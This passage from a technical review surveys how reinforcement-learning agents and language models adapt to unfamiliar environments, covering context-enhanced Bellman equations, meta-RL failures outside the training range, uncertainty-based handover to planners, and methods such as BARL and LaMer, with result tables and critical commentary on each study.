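They approximate the rewards in the same way and put both approximations into the Bellman equation, calling the result the context-enhanced Bellman equation. They prove that for sufficiently smooth environments, and under a limit on the discount factor, the error in a policy's values grows at most as the square of the distance from $c_0$.

The error in such an approximation can grow quickly, as it does for braking distance. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10.2 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.5. A straight-line estimate from that point gives 12.2 metres at a coefficient of 0.4, when the true distance is 12.8. At 0.3 it gives 14.3 metres instead of 17.0, and at 0.1, roughly an icy road, it gives 18 metres instead of 51.

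Chapman and colleagues take each recorded step, shift its outcome to a nearby context and train on the result. In most of their tests with a pendulum and simulated running robots, this worked about as well as domain randomisation over nearby contexts, which needs a simulator for those contexts. But when a simulated cheetah had to run at speeds above 2.6, an agent with ordinary training did better. The method also requires the agent to observe the context and the designers to know the derivatives, so it doesn't deal with hidden parameters.

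### Inside and outside the training range

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must infer the context. Its method, DALI, builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. DALI adds an encoder that summarises recent observations and actions, and trains it to help predict the next observation.

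In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² in testing, and the string's length varied over an equally wide range relative to its normal value. The table gives scores out of 1 for agents that observed positions and speeds directly, based on the middle half of the results from ten training runs.

| Test parameters | Domain randomisation alone | DALI | Agents told the true parameters |
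|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| One inside, one outside | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Outside the training range | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.23–0.28 |

All the methods generalise well to unseen parameter values within the training range but badly to values outside it. Outside the range, DALI scores nearly twice as much as domain randomisation but less than half of what it scores inside. It also beats agents that are given the true parameters, perhaps because those agents overfit to the training values. But when a simulated walker had to extrapolate using camera images, an agent given the parameters did best.

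The walker's score fell much less than the ball-and-cup agent's, from 0.94–0.97 inside the training range to 0.70–0.78 outside it. Röder and colleagues attribute this to less extreme test values for the walker's motor strength. But the walker's motor strength and the ball-and-cup's string length both varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal value in training and between 0.1 and 2 times in testing, and the two tasks used the same ranges for gravity. The difference more likely comes from how the parameters affect each task, so the distance between training and test values is a poor guide to how much performance will fall.

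Nakhaei and colleagues found a similar pattern in policies trained on fixed datasets from 20 tasks. Performance stayed close to normal on unfamiliar tasks whose factors, such as target speed, were within the range seen in training, and fell further on tasks whose factors were outside it.

Whether a test counts as extrapolation can also depend on what the agent observes. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two small model-based agents for 100,000 steps in one room of a four-room grid, then froze them and measured how well they predicted the result of each action elsewhere. When the agents observed their coordinates, prediction errors rose in the other rooms and were largest where both coordinates lay outside the training range. Errors also rose when the experimenters moved the original room 26 or 39 squares away without changing its walls or rules. Agents that observed their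 distances to the nearest obstacles were far less affected, because moving the room does not change those distances.

The distance observations suit this particular change, and Mesbah and Wu regard them as an optimistic case. Their results also concern prediction errors rather than returns. Still, the experiment separates failure to learn the rules of movement from failure to apply them in a new place, which could not be told apart from a fall in test scores alone. The agents had learned the rules, but the coordinates kept them from applying those rules in a new place.

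### Do meta-trained policies go on adapting?

A meta-trained policy adapts by processing its history with fixed weights, and nothing in its training determines how it should respond to a history that no training task could produce. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested such policies on tasks that had zero probability in training. In one experiment, the goal always lay on one quarter of a circle during training and on a different quarter during testing.

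They scored each policy against an agent trained from scratch on the new task. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as that agent, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained network. They tested RL² and VariBAD both with fixed weights and with further training on the new task. They also tested MAML, which learns starting weights that a few rounds of ordinary training can adapt. The scores are averages over all the shifts between training and test tasks.

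| Method | Goal on circle | Same, reward only near goal | Running speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RL², further training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| VariBAD, further training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With fixed weights, the policies kept using the inference they had learned in training, which no longer fit the environment. A VariBAD agent trained with goals on the left kept following the same path to the left when the goal was on the right, without exploring elsewhere. An exact Bayesian agent with the same prior would also search the left first. Once it had ruled out every goal there, Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero, so its belief would be undefined. A network still produces an output at that point, but nothing in its training would make that output sensible.

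Further training helped a great deal but was slow. Each agent trained on the circle for two million steps (20,000 episodes), and in most cases RL² and VariBAD learned the new task more slowly than a network trained from scratch. MAML failed when the agent received a reward only near the goal, because it searched only where goals had been in training and so found no reward to learn from.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, builds the further training into the agent's memory, a small network that takes a gradient step after every observation, including during the test. The method succeeded on over 50 per cent of attempts at kinds of robot-arm task it had never trained on, up to about 40 percentage points above the other methods. Najar and colleagues attribute this to the updates, but in their own comparison, switching the updates off made little difference on the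 smaller of the two robot-arm benchmarks. It did much more harm in a maze with rare rewards and in a pushing task with a hidden goal, where the agent had to gather information during the test. The updates therefore seem to help the agent infer a hidden goal, and something else must explain most of its success on unfamiliar kinds of task.

### What a broader prior costs

Designers can try to include more environments from the start. Suppose the goal has always been on one of ten squares on the left. Ignoring walking distance, a systematic search checks 5.5 squares on average to find it. If the designers add ten squares on the right but give them a combined probability of only 1 per cent, the best policy searches the left first and then the right. It finds goals on the left as quickly as before and no longer misses those on the right. If all 20 squares are equally likely, a search in random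 order checks 10.5 squares on average.

Assigning a small extra probability to goals on the right barely reduces the performance of an agent that plans exactly. It reduces a trained network's performance more, because the network meets those goals in only one episode in a hundred and gets little practice at finding them. Designers can make those goals more common in training, but the network then learns to search as if they were common.

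In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) train several policies rather than commit to one prior. They train each policy for a different degree of shift from the training tasks, then choose among them during the test. This improved results on simulated robots, but it requires training several policies and spending time in the new environment to choose one.

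Choosing training tasks more carefully can also help without widening their range. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulated robot trained on tasks whose two parameters lay between −3 and 3, then was tested on tasks with parameters between −5 and 5. Its shortfall on the test tasks was much smaller when the training tasks were chosen adversarially than when they were drawn uniformly.

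### Noticing that no candidate fits

A belief measures only how likely each candidate is relative to the others, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. The robot on the half-slippery floor could instead check how well each candidate predicts the number of slips. On ice it should slip about 80 times in 100 steps, and the probability of 50 slips or fewer is below one in a billion. On dry floor, 50 slips or more would be just as unlikely. A count near 50 therefore lets the robot reject both candidates, even though Bayes' rule may have left it almost certain of one.

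Such a check takes time. On ice, the robot has a 3 per cent chance of slipping five times or fewer in ten steps, so raising the alarm on that result would give a false alarm on 3 per cent of icy floors. Waiting longer reduces false alarms, but a robot whose belief is wrong then acts on it for longer.

Mesbah and Wu suggest that a learned model's prediction errors could be used to detect unfamiliar environments. However, errors rose in their moved room even though the walls and rules were the same, so higher errors don't always mean that the layout or rules have changed. An agent could train further whenever its errors rise, or it could train continually. Xiong and colleagues found that continual training slightly reduced performance on some familiar tasks, and they leave the automatic detection of unfamiliar tasks to future work.

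### Handing over to a planner

An agent that notices it is uncertain can also pass control to a slower method. Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, combine a fast policy with a small language model that proposes routes. Their system, PACT, runs the policy's network several times on the same observation $o$, switching off random parts of it each time, and measures how much the results disagree:

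$$U(o)=\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,\bar p)+\dots+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N\,\|\,\bar p)}{N}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, $p_i$ gives the action probabilities for $o$ in run $i$, and $\bar p$ is their average over the $N$ runs. If $U$ exceeds 0.1, the agent stops and waits for a plan. A simulator with hand-written rules checks each plan before the agent follows it. If a plan is ready while the policy is still confident, PACT switches to the plan anyway.

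The test used FrozenLake, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The policy had trained on 100 other maps. Scores are average rewards, with 1 for reaching the goal. ASK is an earlier method that uses uncertainty to decide when to query the same language model for a single action.

| Method | 6×6 | 6×6, slippery | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
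| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

PACT did best on every lake, but probably not mainly because of its uncertainty measure. ASK also acts on uncertainty, and it did slightly worse than the policy alone. PACT differs from ASK mainly in that it checks whole plans in a simulator. Given the full map and correct rules, an ordinary search program could find a safe route across the non-slippery lakes without a language model. Gavenski and colleagues acknowledge that needing such rules, or a learned substitute, limits where PACT can be used.

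### Is the uncertainty high where it needs to be?

Measures of disagreement work well in some cases, such as the two-lever experiment of Ni and colleagues. The data in that experiment did not constrain the models' predictions for the unseen lever, so the predictions could differ.

Models that share an assumption can agree and all be wrong. A hundred straight-line models fitted to braking distances near a friction of 0.5 would all predict about 18 metres on the icy road, where the car needs 51. PACT's measure has the same weakness, since $U$ is zero whenever every run of the network gives the same probabilities, even if walking into a hole has the highest probability in every run.

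The uncertainty measure also depends only on the current observation. A map looks the same whether or not the ice is slippery, so a given network produces the same uncertainty in both cases. To detect a change in a hidden parameter, the agent has to compare the predicted outcome with the actual one, as PACT does separately when it replans after a slip.

Designers with a simulator can test an alarm before relying on it by leaving part of the parameter range out of training, then measuring how often the alarm sounds there and in familiar conditions. Gavenski and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1 because the average uncertainty on a separate set of maps was about 0.09. That average shows what is normal for the policy, but not whether uncertainty is higher where the policy is about to fail.

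## Does the same reasoning apply to language models?

A language model working on a mathematics problem can see the whole prompt but doesn't know the right answer, much as the agent in the clothing task sees the picture but not the rule that labels it. Each answer that might be right defines a possible environment, in which that answer earns the reward and all others earn nothing. A model that tries an approach, checks the result and switches to another approach is adapting within an episode. In games and other interactive tasks, the unknown part may be the layout or the rules.

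Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, use this idea to explain why models trained by reinforcement learning often stop, reconsider and go back to an earlier step. They argue that ordinary training gives a model no reason to do this, because once it has learned the answer to every training problem, the best policy is to write that answer immediately, and reconsidering only adds text. They trained a model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely, and limited its responses to 32 tokens (word fragments). The model stopped reasoning and wrote only its final answer. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems. This is evidence that memorising can be optimal in training, but because the limit forced the model to skip its reasoning,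 it doesn't show that ordinary training usually leads to memorising.

### Candidate answers as hypotheses

Their alternative is BARL (Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next 128 tokens. The model writes five solutions to each training problem. The final answers from these solutions, together with the correct answer, form the list of hypotheses.

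After each step, BARL measures how much the step changed the model's probability of giving the correct answer if it had to stop there. This change is the observed reward $r_t$. The reward $r_i$ that candidate answer $y_i$ predicts is the change in the probability of $y_i$. BARL then values the next step by a weighted sum over the candidates,

$$\sum_i Q_i(s_t,a_t)\;\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_t)\;\prod_{k<t}e^{-\beta\,|r_k-r_i(s_k,a_k)|}$$

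after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. $Q_i$ is the value of the step in the environment that belongs to $y_i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_t)$ is the model's current probability of giving that answer. The last factor is a penalty for candidates whose predicted rewards did not match the observed ones.

Suppose a step lowers the model's probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises that of a wrong answer from 0.3 to 0.6. The observed reward is −0.3, but it would have been +0.3 if the wrong answer were correct. With $\beta=1$, the value used in the mathematics experiments, this mismatch of 0.6 multiplies the wrong answer's weight by 0.55. If these are the only two candidates, the correct answer's weight at the next step is 0.38, compared with 0.25 without the penalty. Training therefore favours switching away from a line of reasoning that has made the model more confident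 in a wrong answer.

BARL calculates the observed rewards from the correct answer, so that answer never incurs a penalty. The weights therefore don't represent a belief the model could have formed on its own.

### A toy task and mathematics tests

Zhang and colleagues first tried the idea on a small network that writes the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The network must write the symbol in the prompt three times in a row within 29 symbols, which is just long enough for all 27 possible triplets. The prompt was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in testing. An episode ends at the first success, so if it continues, every triplet so far must have been wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised 000 and 111 and generalised poorly to 2. BARL, which here rewards any candidate triplet that has not yet appeared, did well on the new prompt. Narrowing the candidates to 000, 111 and 222 improved its performance further.

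This comparison favours BARL because its candidates include 222, so BARL rewards the network for writing 222 during training even though no training prompt asks for it. Ordinary training never rewards 222. The result mainly shows the value of including the test task in the prior.

The mathematics tests are more informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs and four problem sets that range from school exercises to olympiad questions.

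| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The progress-reward method also rewards steps that make the correct answer more probable, but it uses no other candidates. Adding the hypotheses therefore gains only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, the difference between the last two columns.

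BARL needed up to 39 per cent fewer tokens than the progress-reward method, and up to 50 per cent fewer than GRPO, to reach the same accuracy over up to six attempts per problem. Zhang and colleagues measured this mainly on the smallest model.

Before training, the smallest model reflected on its own work more often than it did after training with BARL, but it solved fewer problems. When a model writes that it should reconsider, this is useful exploration only if it produces evidence that changes the next step.

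### Can adaptation be exponentially better?

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can achieve an exponentially higher expected return than the best memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state. In their example, four equally likely answers lie at the ends of a branching tree. The memoryless policy goes to one answer and is right a quarter of the time. The adaptive policy rules out each answer that gives no reward and goes back to try another until it succeeds, so its expected return is 1. A tree with $d$ levels of choices has $2^d$ answers, and the memoryless policy's expected return falls to $1/2^d$.

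The proof lets the adaptive policy return to the top after each failure but counts only the fixed policy's first descent. If both can make four descents, a memoryless policy that chooses at random among the four answers each time succeeds with probability $1-(3/4)^4$, or 68 per cent. With more answers, and as many descents as answers, this falls only to about 63 per cent. The exponential gap holds for a policy that repeats the same route every time, but not for the best memoryless policy. With ten levels, the adaptive policy needs more than 500 descents on average to succeed.

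The argument also assumes that the agent sees the reward during its attempt. A model answering a mathematics question gets no such signal, and Zhang and colleagues state that the reward is unavailable at test time. Without it, the model cannot learn which of the four answers is right by trying them all, and it still has only a one in four chance of submitting the correct one.

BARL works around this by using the rewards only in training. At test time the network's only input is the text, so it must have learned to recognise from its own writing when an approach is failing. This is possible when a check, such as substituting a solution back into an equation, provides evidence. Suppose a check passes the right answer 90 per cent of the time and each wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, independently. A model that checks all four answers and picks at random among those that pass, or among all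 four if none do, is right 79 per cent of the time. If its checks are no better than chance, it is right 25 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore supports BARL only as far as the model can check its own work, an ability the theorem does not cover.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) proves a similar exponential gap for tasks where every action does bring an outside observation, such as the answer to a question. The theorem applies better to agents that search, ask questions or use software than to a model reasoning alone.

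### Learning from failed attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train language models with real feedback of this kind. Their method, LaMer, extends the meta-RL approach used in control tasks. The model has up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it begins the next attempt with its earlier actions and reflections in its context, the text it can read while acting. The training return for a step in attempt $n$ is

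$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a later attempt. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.6$, an early action gets some credit if it helps the model succeed later. Training also rewards a reflection according to the result of the next attempt.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks including Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper (uncovering safe squares) and Webshop (buying a product that fits a description). The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for tasks with many steps. It trained on the same number of attempts but treated each one separately. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

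| Task | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

When LaMer retried the MineSweeper boards it had failed, it solved 40 per cent of them on the second attempt, compared with 6 per cent for GiGPO. But LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in both MineSweeper and Webshop, so GiGPO is the better choice if a mistake cannot be undone. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because its attempts have to run one after another.

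The GiGPO agents in this table could not see their earlier attempts. When the experimenters gave them the same memory as LaMer, their success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9 per cent in Sokoban and 60.4 per cent in MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0 per cent in Webshop. Access to earlier attempts therefore explains less than a third of LaMer's advantage.

Performance also depends on what the memory contains. With reflections alone, LaMer solved 56.4 per cent of Sokoban puzzles, but with only the record of past actions it solved 34.8 per cent, fewer than GiGPO without any memory. Sokoban's board and rules are fully visible, so the model's uncertainty concerns the consequences of its own plans, which it could in principle work out without acting. A failed attempt shows some of those consequences, leaving the model less to work out.

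The experimenters tested transfer in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. LaMer succeeded in 81.0 per cent of the cooling tasks and 50.2 per cent of the moving tasks, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. LaMer had a similar lead on two of the four familiar chores, so the result shows that its advantage survives a modest change of task. Cooling an object, for example, is much like heating one, which was among the training chores.

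### Did later work confirm the result?

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran LaMer alongside their own method, also with Qwen3-4B. LaMer beat GiGPO at tic-tac-toe (60.2 to 41.4 per cent) and narrowly in ALFWorld, but lost in Sokoban (68.8 to 71.9 per cent) and Webshop (70.3 to 79.7 per cent), where it had won in the original results. It also did worse in a simple form of poker.

Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before each move, which LaMer's developers had switched off, and GiGPO scored far higher in Sokoban than in the original experiment. A model that plans better from the start may have less to learn from a failed attempt. The reversal suggests that LaMer's advantage depends on the set-up.

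MAGE rewards each attempt for improving on the one before. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to the score of the last attempt, so the model can do poorly on earlier attempts without lowering its total reward. MAGE eventually solved every Webshop task and raised its success rate in Sokoban from an initial 40.6 per cent to 77.3 per cent.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) extends the approach to search agents, training them over a series of attempts with reflections in between. *Meta-TTL* (2026) also extends it, but leaves the acting model unchanged and learns instructions for a second model, which guides the acting model's improvement between attempts. Meta-TTL scored higher than the methods it was compared with on text adventures and web tasks.

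### Is ordinary training enough?

A language model's context already holds everything the model has written and observed in an episode, so the model is not the memoryless policy of the theorems. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues, who interpret learning from examples in the context as implicit Bayesian inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning on varied tasks may therefore already teach a model to adapt.

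This view is right in principle within a single episode. If the tasks have hidden parameters and the model sees feedback as it acts, ordinary training on many tasks maximises the same objective as RL² with a lifetime of one episode. But training on separate attempts never rewards a model for using what it learned in an earlier attempt.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, then gave it three attempts at each of two unfamiliar games. In a maze, its success on the third attempt was 22 per cent before training, 45 per cent after ordinary training and 55 per cent after training over three attempts. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the figures were 27, 21 and 59 per cent. Ordinary training produced most of the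 improvement in the maze and none in Mastermind. It also taught the model to look elsewhere after a failure. On its second attempt in the maze, the model visited an average of 1.6 new positions before training, 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 after training over three attempts. The model also learned to reflect on past attempts without any instruction to do so.

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) used sequences of ten tasks that share a hidden regularity. In one game, the model must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer always comes from the same small set. They trained Qwen3-8B on four games, either one task at a time or in whole sequences. The table gives the total reward over ten tasks.

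| Game | Before training | Single tasks | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 6.73 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.63 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 8.61 | 8.89 |
| Secretary (accepting or rejecting candidates) | 4.76 | 6.35 | 9.54 |

Training on single tasks produced more than half of the total improvement, but largely by making the model better at each task. In the secretary game, the reward of the model trained on single tasks fell by 43 per cent between the first and last task, while the reward of the model trained on sequences rose by 33 per cent.

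Mittal and colleagues tested what sequence training had taught by letting one model start a number-guessing sequence and another finish it. Replacing the model that finished raised the later rewards by 13 to 30 per cent, while replacing the one that started raised them by 1 to 17 per cent. So the training had mainly taught the model to use evidence already in its context. Transfer to unfamiliar games was weaker. After training on three games, total reward on the fourth was on average only 14 per cent higher than before training.

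A model may not learn to ask good questions even when it has all the evidence in its context and trains over whole episodes. Nath and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to identify a secret number by asking about its properties. GRPO, which gave every question in an episode the same credit, raised the model's success rate from 8.0 to 14.7 per cent. Their method, ECHO, used the same rewards but credited each question separately, mainly for the share of remaining candidates it eliminated. With ECHO, the model succeeded 45.3 per cent of the time, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model without special training for the game. This kind of credit is easy to calculate when designers can list every candidate number, but much harder to calculate for an open-ended web search. Nath and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which may keep better track of evidence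 on their own, would still need question-by-question credit.
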